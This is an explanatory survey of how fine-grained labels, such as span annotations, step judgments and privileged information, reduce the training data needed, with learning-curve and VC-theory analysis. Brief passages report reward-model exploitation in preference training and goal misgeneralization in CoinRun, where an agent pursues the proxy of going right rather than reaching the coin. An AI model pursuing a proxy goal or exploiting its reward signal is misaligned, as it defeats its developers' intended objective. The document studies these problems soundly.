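# How much fine-grained supervision reduces the data needed to instill intended behavior

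## What fine-grained labels are and how a saving in data is measured

Fine-grained supervision is the practice of training a machine-learning model on labels that give more detail than an overall judgment of its output. These labels may mark the part of the output that the judgment applies to, explain the judgment, or split it into separate judgments. For example, annotators can mark a language model's reply only as right or wrong, or they can also identify the false sentence and write down why it is false. Developers who use fine-grained labels hope the model will need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. They also hope it will learn the rule they intended, since training on overall judgments alone might teach it a different rule that fits the same examples.

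### One reply, labeled several ways

An example from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) can introduce most of the vocabulary. A user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer because water boils at a lower temperature there. The stated reason is true, but water reaches a lower boiling point sooner, so the claim that it takes longer is false.

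An outcome label is a single verdict on this whole reply, such as "incorrect" or two points out of five. For an outcome-level preference, the annotator compares the reply with another and picks the better one, without giving a reason or marking a specific part. A training algorithm cannot infer from either label that half the reply was sound.

A span label marks the stretch of text that is good or bad, here the first sentence, and often adds the type of fault. Wu and colleagues used three types: irrelevant or repetitive text, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators mark what they liked and disliked and choose reasons from a list. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per reply.

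A rationale is the evidence or reasoning behind a label. It can be a highlighted part of the input or a written explanation, such as "a lower boiling point means the water gets there sooner." For images, it is usually a box. If the user had attached a photograph of a pot with a thermometer in it, the annotator would draw a rectangle around the thermometer.

Step judgments grade each step of a reply separately, so they can mark a reason as right and the conclusion drawn from it as wrong. Training on such judgments is called process supervision, and training on the end result alone is called outcome supervision. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps in mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, about eleven per solution. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate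 form of supervision in which only every k-th step gets a label; if k is large enough, only the outcome is labeled. In all these regimes the learner can read every step, but the labels may not show which steps are correct. For models that act in an environment, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds feedback on a single action taken in a particular state.

One way to order the kinds of label is by how much of the annotator's judgment they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts full written critiques at one end of such a scale, scores for each step in between, and preferences at the other end, where the whole judgment is reduced to a single number.

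### Training-only information and steps the model must write

A developer can use the annotator's sentence about boiling points in two ways. The first is to use it to shape training, while the finished model still sees only the question and gives only the answer. The sentence is then privileged information, meaning information about training examples that the model will not have when it is used. Vladimir Vapnik's theory of privileged information covers this case. The second is to train the model to write the reason before it answers, so it has to produce a new reason for every new question.

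Boxes and highlighted words are normally used only during training, while a model trained on worked solutions normally learns to write out its own. Step judgments are mixed, because the model writes the steps itself but the verdicts on them exist only during training. A model that writes out its reasoning also uses more computation on each question, which may account for some of its improvement. An experiment has to separate that effect from what the model learned from the labels.

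A model can also receive explanations after training. For each new example, the method in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) retrieves explanations of past examples and adds them to the model's input. Tayal and colleagues treat critiques that a model receives while working on a task as a separate category. These critiques can fix one answer, but they don't change the model's parameters, so they can't replace training data.

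### Reward models and preference training

People are too slow to score every output a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model to imitate their judgments. This reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Developers usually fit it to preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the annotators' actual preferences. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a common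 test of reward models, the share of unseen pairs they rank correctly. An outcome reward model scores whole outputs, while a process reward model scores steps. Lightman and colleagues multiply the process reward model's step probabilities to get one score for a solution.

Preference training uses such judgments to change the language model. In the standard method Liu and colleagues describe, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations, fit a reward model to preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the expected reward of the model's replies. A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model keeps the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly. Finer labels work with both methods. Wu and colleagues reward each sentence separately.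 In their illustration, the false claim about boiling water gets −0.5 for factuality and the true reason gets +0.5, while a preference-based reward model gives the whole reply a single score of −0.35. CH-Wang and colleagues have the model rewrite the disliked spans and use the original and rewritten versions as a preference pair.

### Learning curves and the data ratio

A learning curve plots a model's expected error on new examples against the number of training examples, n. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review the research on such curves and find no universal form, but a power law with a floor often fits well:

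error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here c is the error that remains no matter how much data is added, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast it falls. Researchers can compare two kinds of label by plotting both curves and measuring the horizontal distance between them at equal error. For a given level of performance, the data ratio is the number of examples needed with outcome labels divided by the number needed with fine-grained labels. A ratio of 3 means that fine-grained labels reach the same performance with a third of the examples.

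*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) uses the horizontal distance to measure the value of a prompt rather than of labels. The prompt is a short text pattern that turns a classification task into filling in a blank. The paper averages the gap over the accuracies that both curves reached. The prompt was worth about 3,500 training examples on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of word senses it did harm, and was worth minus 424. These figures are differences, but a ratio carries over better from one dataset size to another. If two curves share b and c, the ratio is the same at every level of error, while the number of examples saved grows as error falls.

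Most experiments report only the gap in accuracy at one dataset size, which is not enough to determine the saving in data. Suppose that n outcome labels give 20% error and n fine-grained labels give 18%. If the outcome-label curve follows the power law, the data ratio is ((20 − c)/(18 − c))^(1/b), with c in percentage points. Viering and Loog report exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 in one large study of neural networks and from 0.3 to 0.7 in another, so the same two-point gap can correspond to very different savings.

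| Exponent b | Data ratio with no floor | Data ratio with a 15% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 4.5 | about 1,480 |
| 0.35 | 1.35 | 4.3 |
| 0.70 | 1.16 | 2.1 |

If the floor were 18% or more, no number of outcome labels would match the fine-grained result, and the ratio would be infinite. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a real example of a flat curve. A model trained on 400,000 worked examples scored 60% on a mathematics contest, and the company extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million, five times as many.

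The ratio also depends on which parameter of the curve the finer labels change. If they lower a and leave b unchanged, the ratio stays constant. If they raise b, the ratio grows as the target error falls. With a = 1 and no floor, moving b from 0.5 to 1 saves a factor of 10 at 10% error and a factor of 100 at 1%. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of two learning methods whose curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, so a saving at 500 examples may be a loss at 50,000. The shape of a curve also depends partly on the task. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) presents a model in which situations that occur equally often give an exponential curve and a long tail of rare situations gives a power law, so a ratio measured on one mix of cases may not hold on another.

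Estimates from fitted curves are also imprecise. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) fitted several hundred curves for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and 424 of the curves rose. For 143 of those, the 95% interval for the amount of data needed to reach half the gain spanned more than a factor of ten. When a data ratio of 2 is reported from a handful of training runs, the true ratio could easily be 1 or 5.

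### Examples, hours and computation

Measuring a saving in examples requires a fixed unit. One pair of replies annotated by the method of CH-Wang and colleagues yields about 10.4 preference pairs for training, while an ordinary comparison yields one. The method would therefore seem to need more data if we counted training pairs, but could seem to need less if we counted annotated replies. The choice of unit also matters for reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces their learning curve from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but each prompt has 300 comparisons, so the curve covers only 2 to 1,000 prompts.

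Annotator hours are a separate quantity, since a data ratio of 2 saves no labor if each finer label takes twice as long. Sometimes outcome labels take no labor. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers automatically but needed people to label the steps, so in such a domain even a large data ratio may save no labor.

The amount of computation can change independently of both. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes its own answers and a stronger model grades every token (a word or part of one). Thinking Machines reached 70% on the contest with 9 to 30 times less computation than it estimated further training on worked examples would need. The grades came from the stronger model, so this figure doesn't measure how many human labels were saved. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding each sentence reduced toxic output in fewer training steps than giving one reward per reply,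 but it required more calls to the reward model.

### How much information a label can hold

A label with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A span in a 300-word reply can begin at any word and end at that word or a later one, so there are 300 + 299 + … + 1 = 45,150 possible spans.

| Label | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two replies, no ties | 2 | 1 bit |
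| One span in a 300-word reply | 45,150 | 15.5 bits |
| One box on a 100 × 100 grid | 25,502,500 | 24.6 bits |
| Right or wrong for each of 20 steps | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Place of the first wrong step among 20, or none | 21 | 4.4 bits |

The last row describes the labels of Lightman and colleagues, who deliberately stopped labeling each solution at its first mistake. Such labels give the same information as an outcome label, except that they also locate the first error when the solution is wrong. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts information the same way for a whole training run. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, provides at most 320,000 bits, while the information from training on written text grows with the number of tokens.

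The limits in the table assume that every value of a label is equally likely. Labels are more predictable than that, so the table does not forecast that spans save a factor of 15. A preference that the model could already guess with 90% confidence conveys 0.47 bits on average. If annotators always mark one whole sentence in a 15-sentence reply, a span conveys at most 3.9 bits.

Some of the remainder reflects the annotator more than the reply. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on which reply was better but negligible agreement on exact spans. They interpret this variation as a sign of how broad human preferences are, since annotators who don't mark a fault may still agree that it is one when someone else points it out. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on the exact boundaries of errors, but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The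 bits used to specify exact boundaries are therefore probably of little use.

Some of the information in a label can also be irrelevant to the goal. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why reinforcement learning with a single success-or-failure reward per attempt can improve a language model markedly in as few as ten training steps, and why it beats training on every token of the model's own successful attempts. The post offers an explanation it labels speculative, which is that the single bit is entirely about the goal, while most of the token-level information is about wording that doesn't affect success. It adds that the single-bit reward works only for models that are already strong, because a weak model still has too many bits to learn.

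Counting bits therefore cannot replace measuring the learning curve. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the value of feedback as dependent on what the reward model already contains, and suggests estimating that value from the learning curve. Tayal and colleagues' 2026 survey of written feedback found it still unclear when such feedback makes learning more efficient.

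### What "intended behavior" adds to accuracy

The measures described so far use error on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Developers usually also want the model to follow the intended rule on new kinds of input. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses a standard demonstration, the video game CoinRun. The agent's task is to reach a coin, which always lies at the far right of the level during training. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignores it. The coin's position was a spurious cue, a feature that predicts success in training but is not part of the intended rule.

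*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes models that become incapable after a distribution shift from models that stay capable but pursue the wrong objective. The second case is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it for any kind of learning and says that it occurs when a model keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Reward models have a related problem, because the comparisons used to train them do not fully determine their scores outside the range that the data cover (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

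Ordinary test accuracy can miss all this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous shift as one from training situations that almost never distinguish the true goal from a proxy to later situations that mostly do. Suppose one training example in 1,000 distinguishes them. A model that follows the proxy still scores 99.9% on a test from the same source, and a set of 1,000 outcome labels has a 37% chance of containing no distinguishing example. A mark on the coin would provide information about the difference in all 1,000 examples. If training uses that mark, the data ratio could be very large on a test with moved coins while staying close to 1 on the ordinary test.

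## Vapnik's theory of privileged information

Vladimir Vapnik, who helped found statistical learning theory, asked why human students seem to need far fewer examples than learning machines do. He answered that students have teachers, who give explanations and comparisons along with the correct answers. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) sets out a theory of how a machine could use this extra information and how much data it might save.

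### Triplets and the teacher

Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1. In Vapnik's framework each training example is a triplet (x, x*, y), where x* is the teacher's comment on x. The learner still looks for a rule f(x) that makes as few errors as possible on new inputs. The rule takes only x as input, so the comments are used only in training.

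Vapnik and Izmailov give the example of a program that classifies biopsy images as cancerous or not. Past images come with a pathologist's report, which describes what the cells are doing. But surgeons sometimes need an answer during an operation, when there is no time to consult a pathologist, so the program must work from pixels alone. The "teacher" doesn't have to be a person. If the task is to predict the result of surgery from information available beforehand, x* can be the hospital's record of complications during and after past operations.

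### Two rates of learning

The hoped-for reduction in data comes from a gap between two guarantees in learning theory. Both depend on the VC dimension h of the set of rules the learner chooses from. This is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that call a number positive if it lies above some threshold have h = 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. For straight lines in a plane, h = 3. A set with a larger h can fit more patterns by chance, so it takes more data to rule out a lucky fit.

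If some rule in the set classifies every training example correctly, its error on new examples is at most of order h/n, where n is the number of training examples. If no rule does, the best-fitting rule's error on new examples exceeds its training error by at most order √(h/n). Both bounds hold with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference between the slow and fast rates by comparing 100,000 examples with 320. These figures follow from setting h = 1, where the slow rate gives √(1/100,000) ≈ 0.0032 and the fast rate reaches the same value at n ≈ 316. Lecture notes from Princeton University give the corresponding rule of thumb, that √m examples can replace m, but the rule depends on h. With h = 100, the slow rate gives about 0.032 at 100,000 examples, and the fast rate needs about 3,200 examples to match it.

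In general, reaching an error bound of ε takes h/ε examples at the fast rate and h/ε² at the slow rate. The slow rate therefore needs 1/ε times as many examples, whatever the value of h. Raising the exponent b of a learning curve from 0.5 to 1 reduces the data needed by the same factor, which grows as ε shrinks. The factor for the two rates compares worst-case guarantees, and actual learning curves may follow neither rate.

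### The Oracle SVM

Vapnik and Izmailov explain the gap by counting unknowns in a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible margin on either side. If the data are separable, the SVM minimizes w·w subject to

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

where w holds one weight for each of N features. If the data are not separable, no w meets all these constraints. The SVM then lets each example fall short by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0, its slack, and minimizes w·w + C·Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ. An example with slack 0.5 is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. The constant C sets the price of slack.

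With 50 features and 1,000 examples, the separable problem has 50 weights to estimate, while the non-separable problem has 50 weights and 1,000 slacks. Each new example adds an unknown there, so the examples never outnumber the unknowns. Vapnik and Izmailov guessed that this causes the slow rate.

To support the guess they imagine an oracle, a teacher who knows the best rule in the set and supplies the slack ξᵢ⁰ that each example would have under it. The learner then minimizes w·w subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰, which leaves only the N weights and b to find. For this Oracle SVM, with probability at least 1 − η,

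error ≤ P(ξ⁰ > 1) + O((h − ln η)/n)

P(ξ⁰ > 1) is the best rule's error rate, so the learner approaches the best rule at the fast rate even though the classes overlap. An ordinary SVM has to infer whether a hard-to-fit example is noise or evidence that the boundary is misplaced, whereas the oracle provides this information for every training example.

### SVM+ and the conditions for the fast rate

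No real teacher knows these slacks. SVM+, which Vapnik introduced in 2006, instead estimates them from the comments with a slack function, w*·x* + b*. In the version given by Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, the learner minimizes

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C·Σ(w*·xᵢ* + b*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + b*) and w*·xᵢ* + b* ≥ 0 for every example. The first term widens the margin, the second limits how complicated the slack function can be, and the third charges for slack. If the comment is a single number, such as the annotator's confidence in the label, two unknowns now replace 1,000 slacks. The finished classifier uses only w and b.

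Gavrilov (2012) notes a practical drawback of SVM+ in the slides *SVM+*: a developer must tune four settings, where an SVM has two. Gavrilov also shows that SVM+ becomes an ordinary SVM as γ approaches zero, so a developer can lower γ to remove the influence of a useless comment.

Let h* be the VC dimension of the set of slack functions. For a learner that fits a rule and a slack function together in this way, Vapnik and Izmailov give the bound

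error ≤ P(the fitted slack function allows an error) + O((h + h* − ln η)/n)

The second term shrinks at the fast rate, though it includes h* because the learner must also learn to read the comments. The first term is harder to reduce because the learner has to find a good slack function from the same n examples. In standard situations this term approaches its best value only at the rate √(h*/n), so the overall rate is slow again. Vapnik and Izmailov reply that convergence can be faster for well-chosen comments, and they treat choosing them as the teacher's skill. They call it a guess that a really intelligent teacher can choose such comments.

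The learner therefore keeps the fast rate only if some available slack function tracks the best rule's slacks, h* is small, and the learner converges to that function faster than 1/√n. If only the last condition fails, a simple comment can still help. The main term in the bound is then √(h*/n), compared with √(h/n) for an ordinary SVM. As the target error falls, the ratio of the data an ordinary SVM needs to the data this learner needs levels off at h/h*, which is 25 when h = 100 and h* = 4.

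### Privileged ERM and the cost of a misleading comment

Pechyony and Vapnik's 2010 paper replaced the guess with explicit conditions. Their starting point is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. Their method, Privileged ERM, picks a rule f together with a correcting function φ, which predicts from the comment how much loss an example should have. The combined loss on one example is

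(1/C)·ℓ*(φ(x*), y) + max(0, ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ*(φ(x*), y))

where ℓ is the loss of the rule and ℓ* the loss that φ assigns. If both losses are 0 or 1 and C = 1, this has a simple reading. The correcting function marks some examples to ignore, and the learner pays one point for each ignored example and one for each remaining example that f gets wrong.

The main condition is strict, because some available φ must reproduce the best rule's loss on every example that can occur. Under this condition and some technical assumptions, Pechyony and Vapnik prove that the learned rule's error approaches the best rule's error at a rate of 1/n. If no φ meets the condition, their bound still converges at 1/n, but possibly to a higher error. A teacher who misjudges which examples are hard could therefore lead the learner quickly to a worse rule.

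In their worked example, the learner uses a threshold to divide four points on a line. The best rule errs with probability 1/4 − 2ε, and a rival that divides the points differently errs with probability 1/4 + ε. If ε is small, outcome labels barely distinguish the two rules, and ordinary ERM learns at the slow rate until n reaches about 1/(18ε²). That is 556 examples for ε = 0.01 and about 55,600 for ε = 0.001. The teacher's comments widen the gap between the rules by placing the same four points on a second line so that any correcting function compatible with the rival has an error of at least 1/2. With these comments, the bound for Privileged ERM converges at the fast rate from the twelfth example on, however small ε is.

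### The limit on capacity

Pechyony and Vapnik's bound relied on a lemma stating that the VC dimension of the combined losses is the sum of the separate ones. Sharoni and Sabato's *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) gives a counterexample with three points. In each pattern below, 1 marks a point where a function produces a loss and 0 marks a point where it does not. The rules produce the patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, and the correcting functions produce 000, 001, 010 and 101. Neither set contains all four possible patterns on any two of the points, so each has VC dimension 1. The combined loss is 1 wherever either function has a 1. Pairing 001 with 010 gives 011, and pairing 110 with 001 gives 111. With the six distinct patterns already in the two sets, this makes all eight, so the combined VC dimension is 3, while the lemma gives 2.

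Repeating the construction gives a combined VC dimension of 3d, for any d, where the lemma gives 2d. For losses of 0 or 1, Sharoni and Sabato prove instead that the combined VC dimension is at most about 13.8·(h + h* + 1). This correction raises the constant in the bound but does not change the 1/n rate.

Their more damaging result concerns when Privileged ERM has a better guarantee than ordinary ERM. The standard bound for ordinary ERM is roughly

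ê + √(ê·R) + R, with R of order h·log(n)/n

where ê is the training error. The bound for Privileged ERM replaces ê with the share of examples it ignores plus the share it keeps and still gets wrong. Sharoni and Sabato show that this sum is never smaller than ê. Any advantage must therefore come from the terms containing R, and those terms now include h* as well as the capacity of the combined class. They conclude that the privileged guarantee can be better only if h* is at most about 2.25h. The case in which they prove an improvement is narrower still: h* is no larger than h, the ignored examples are exactly ones that the best-fitting rule gets wrong, and few other errors remain. If ê = 0, there is no improvement in the guarantee at all, because ordinary ERM already learns at the fast rate and the comments only add something more to estimate.

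The limit rules out many rich comments. Linear functions of k features have VC dimension k + 1, so a linear classifier on 100 features has h = 101, and a linear function of the comment could use at most about 226 features. A confidence score uses one feature, but a written report converted into 1,000 numbers far exceeds the limit. Sharoni and Sabato's own example trains a classifier for low-resolution images using high-resolution versions as x*, which are much richer than the ordinary input.

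This limits only what one method can guarantee in the worst case, so rich comments may still help on particular problems. Sharoni and Sabato also note that practical methods minimize a smoother substitute for the error count, and that comments identifying outliers might make this minimization easier. For large neural networks, the bounds are little evidence for or against a benefit. If h exceeds n, both guarantees allow an error of 100%, so they don't imply any data ratio.

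### One weight per example

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that any SVM+ classifier can also be obtained from a weighted SVM, which minimizes ½‖w‖² + Σcᵢξᵢ and so can penalize slack differently for each example. Each weight cᵢ is the sum of the multipliers on that example's two constraints in the SVM+ solution. SVM+ therefore extracts very little from a pathologist's report, because the reports affect the classifier only through one non-negative weight per image, however long they are.

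The reverse does not hold, because in the SVM+ solution the average loss under these weights is never below the plain average. SVM+ therefore tends to put more weight on hard examples. Lapin and colleagues give a case with three points at 1, 2 and 3, labeled +, − and +, with weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM classifies the first two correctly and gives the third a slack of 4. Its weighted average loss is 0.67 and its plain average is 1.33, so no comments could lead SVM+ to this classifier. This can matter when the data contain outliers. In their toy problem, two extreme outliers drag an ordinary SVM close to chance. Giving these high-loss points zero weight restores a nearly optimal boundary, but SVM+ tends to give such points more weight.

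A teacher who can say how much each example should count can therefore supply those weights directly and skip SVM+. SVM+ is useful if the teacher has only indirect evidence of how difficult the examples are, and the learner must work out how to convert that evidence into weights.

### Knowledge transfer

Vapnik and Izmailov's other mechanism uses more of the comment's content. It relies on the teacher having a specialized vocabulary. Pixels can describe any picture, so rules on pixels need a large VC dimension, but a pathologist's terms describe only the growth of cancer, and a simple rule on those terms may be enough. Knowledge transfer then has four steps:

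1. Learn a rule that predicts the label y from the comment x*.
2. Break that rule into a small number m of fragments. These can be individual features of the comment, or measures of how similar it is to a few reference comments.
3. For each fragment k, learn a function φₖ(x) that predicts its value from the ordinary input.
4. Combine the predictions into a final rule, f(x) = δ₁φ₁(x) + … + δₘφₘ(x) + b.

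The finished program takes a biopsy image, predicts what the pathologist would have noted, and classifies the image from those predictions. Vapnik and Izmailov hope that each fragment is simpler to learn than the whole rule. They measure the teacher's knowledge by κ, the VC dimension needed on x divided by the VC dimension needed on x*, and expect a larger κ to mean fewer examples. They expect no gain if the rule on x* is linear and the learner transfers it whole, because there is then only one fragment, and predicting it from x is about as hard as the original problem.

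They do not prove that transfer succeeds, and support the claim with one experiment on aerial video. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed later theory, including work on generalized distillation, in which a model without the comments imitates one that has them. It concluded that the proofs either assume that knowledge transfers or establish it only in simplified linear models. It is easy to check that a rule with access to x* is more accurate, but hard to know in advance how much of that accuracy a rule on x can recover. *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) did prove that privileged information reduces the data needed in one structured setting, where x* consists of measurements taken between the time of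 prediction and the outcome, and the series follows a linear system with Gaussian noise.

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, treat the value of a comment and its transfer separately. They average exp(−λ × training error) over all candidate rules, which gives a larger number when more of the candidates fit the data well. They do this for rules that see x* and for rules that don't, and define ΔZ as the logarithm of the first average minus the logarithm of the second. A positive ΔZ means a better guarantee for a hypothetical learner that keeps the comments after training. A learner that loses them also gets a better guarantee if ΔZ > λD, where D is the rise in average training error when the comments are removed. This test does not depend on a particular algorithm, but it compares only guarantees, and the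 averages may be hard to compute for large models.

### The comments that the theory favors

Ding and Akoglu (2026) complain in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* that the theory gives no constructive principles for designing privileged information, but it does at least favor some comments over others. For SVM+ and Privileged ERM, the best comment is short and concerns the difficulty of the example, such as a note that the label is doubtful, the case is borderline, or the patient had an unrelated complication. Such a comment predicts where even the best rule will fail, with a small h*. Knowledge transfer favors a comment written in a small fixed vocabulary, with several separate terms, each of which the learner can predict from the input.

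A free-form explanation fits neither description well. SVM+ could use the annotator's sentence about boiling points only to estimate how hard the example is, and would discard the physics the sentence explains.

The theory also helps little with spurious cues. In the CoinRun game, "go to the coin" and "go right" both fit the training data without error. This leaves no slack to explain, and ê is already zero, even though a mark on the coin would distinguish the two rules.

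## Theory of labels that mark relevant features or show intermediate steps

Marking the coin in CoinRun would help the learner eliminate hypotheses, because it can discard every rule that disagrees with a label. An outcome label eliminates rules that give the wrong answer on that example, while a finer label can also eliminate rules that reach the right answer from the wrong features or by the wrong steps. The theory concerns how many more rules the finer label eliminates and what the annotator must do so that the learner can eliminate them safely.

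### Finding three bits among a thousand

Suppose each input is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the intended rule outputs 1 if an odd number of three particular bits are 1. The learner knows that the rule is a parity of three bits, but not which three. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 candidate triples. Since 27 binary labels can form only 2²⁷ (about 134 million) patterns, no learner can always find the triple from fewer than 28 labels. Each random example eliminates a given wrong triple with probability 1/2, so 34 examples eliminate all the wrong triples with 99% probability.

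If the learner knows that the rule is a parity, a single rationale that names the three bits identifies it, which gives a data ratio of about 30. If the rule could be any function of the three bits, the learner would still have to see the output for all eight combinations of their values, which takes about 22 random examples on average.

Adding an intermediate label to each example, such as the parity of the first two of the three bits, instead lets the learner search for that pair first and then look for the third bit in the same examples.

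| Label on each example | Fewest examples that can suffice | Candidates in the largest search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28 | 166,167,000 triples |
| Answer and parity of two of the bits | 19 | 499,500 pairs |
| Answer and names of the three bits | 1 | none |

The intermediate label saves only a third of the examples, but it makes the largest search more than 300 times smaller.

The size of the search matters because gradient training improves a neural network through small changes that reduce the error, rather than by checking candidates one by one. With parity, almost no small change reduces the error. A model that has found two of the three bits still scores 50%, the same as one that has found none. Gradient training may therefore need far more examples than the 28 to 34 that are enough to identify the rule.

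*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies a harder version, in which the rule is the parity of half the input bits. The intermediate labels give the parity of two relevant bits at a time, then of two such pairs, and so on up to the answer, so each label depends on only two earlier values. The paper proves that when a simple recurrent network is trained on these labels, the number of examples and gradient updates it needs grows only polynomially with the input length. Without the labels, the number of updates grows exponentially.

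Their experiments with a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a standard language model from 2018, showed the same gap. 32 input bits have about 601 million possible subsets of 16, so 30 labels could in principle identify the right one. The Transformer learned nothing from answers alone in over 2 million training steps, but learned the task easily with intermediate labels.

Wies and colleagues note that their exponential result covers only full gradient descent, which computes each update from all the data. Other researchers have shown that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights. A broader result in the same paper covers any learning method that runs in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such method can learn certain rules from answers alone, even though a computer can evaluate those rules quickly, but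 a network can learn them efficiently from enough intermediate labels. This can require a label for every logic gate in a circuit that computes the rule. For parity, the number of labels per example grows in proportion to the input length, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number would be enough.

### Annotators who point to features

Real annotators can't name the exact inputs to a rule, so theories of feature feedback assume something weaker. In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) consider a person who sorts documents into categories and highlights a word or two in each, such as "filibuster" in a document about politics. That word is too rare to help much by itself, so their algorithm treats it as a pointer to a topic. In their model, some topics predict a category and others predict nothing. A document gets its category from one of its predictive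 topics, chosen at random with probability proportional to the topic's weight.

If documents are labeled only with categories, finding an assignment of categories to topics that fits the data is NP-complete, so nobody knows a generally efficient method. If annotators also highlight words, the learner can count how often each topic's highlights come with each category. Poulis and Dasgupta prove that this works if the annotator is not systematically misleading. For example, it is enough that at least 80% of the highlights pointing to a predictive topic come with the right category, and that no wrong category accounts for more than 20% of the highlights for any topic. The annotator must also not consistently avoid a predictive topic. If the predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents needed grows linearly with the number of predictive topics and only logarithmically with the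 total number of topics.

For linear classifiers, they propose a smaller penalty on the weights of highlighted features, divided by some c > 1. If the annotator highlights exactly the features that the best classifier uses, the main term of the error bound is proportional to

√((‖x_R‖² + ‖x_o‖²/c)/n)

where x_R is the relevant part of the input and x_o is the rest. Suppose every document contains 200 distinct words, 10 of them relevant, so that the squared lengths are 10 and 190. With c = 10, the sum inside the bracket falls from 200 to 29, and the same guarantee takes about 7 times fewer documents. However large c is, the factor stays below 20, because the learner still has to fit weights to the relevant words.

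A feature that separates two categories may be easier to give than one that predicts a whole category. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that classifies a seahorse as a mammal and gives a horse as its most similar earlier example. The teacher answers that the seahorse is a fish and that the distinguishing feature is "lives in water." This feature only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's group, so it doesn't matter that some other mammals live in water. The theory assumes that the animals fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that for any two groups with different labels, the teacher can name a single feature that is true of everything in one and false of everything in the other.

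Under these assumptions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes. It keeps a list of conditions for each group it has seen, and every mistake adds one condition to one list. There are at most m lists with at most m conditions each. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, which can be infinite. In one run on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) extends the approach to annotators who make some errors, and its bounds also don't depend on the number of features.

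Making the data requirement independent of the number of features may save only a little data. In the parity example, increasing the number of bits from 1,000 to a million raises the minimum number of outcome labels only from 28 to 58. The savings in computation can be much larger, because rules of the kind Dasgupta and colleagues study are hard to learn efficiently from labels alone.

### Constraints on what the model responds to

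A developer can also turn an explanation into a constraint on the model, for instance that its output must not change when an image's background does. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyzes constraints on the model's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input feature. The learner picks the rule with the lowest training error among those that satisfy the constraint to within a tolerance τ.

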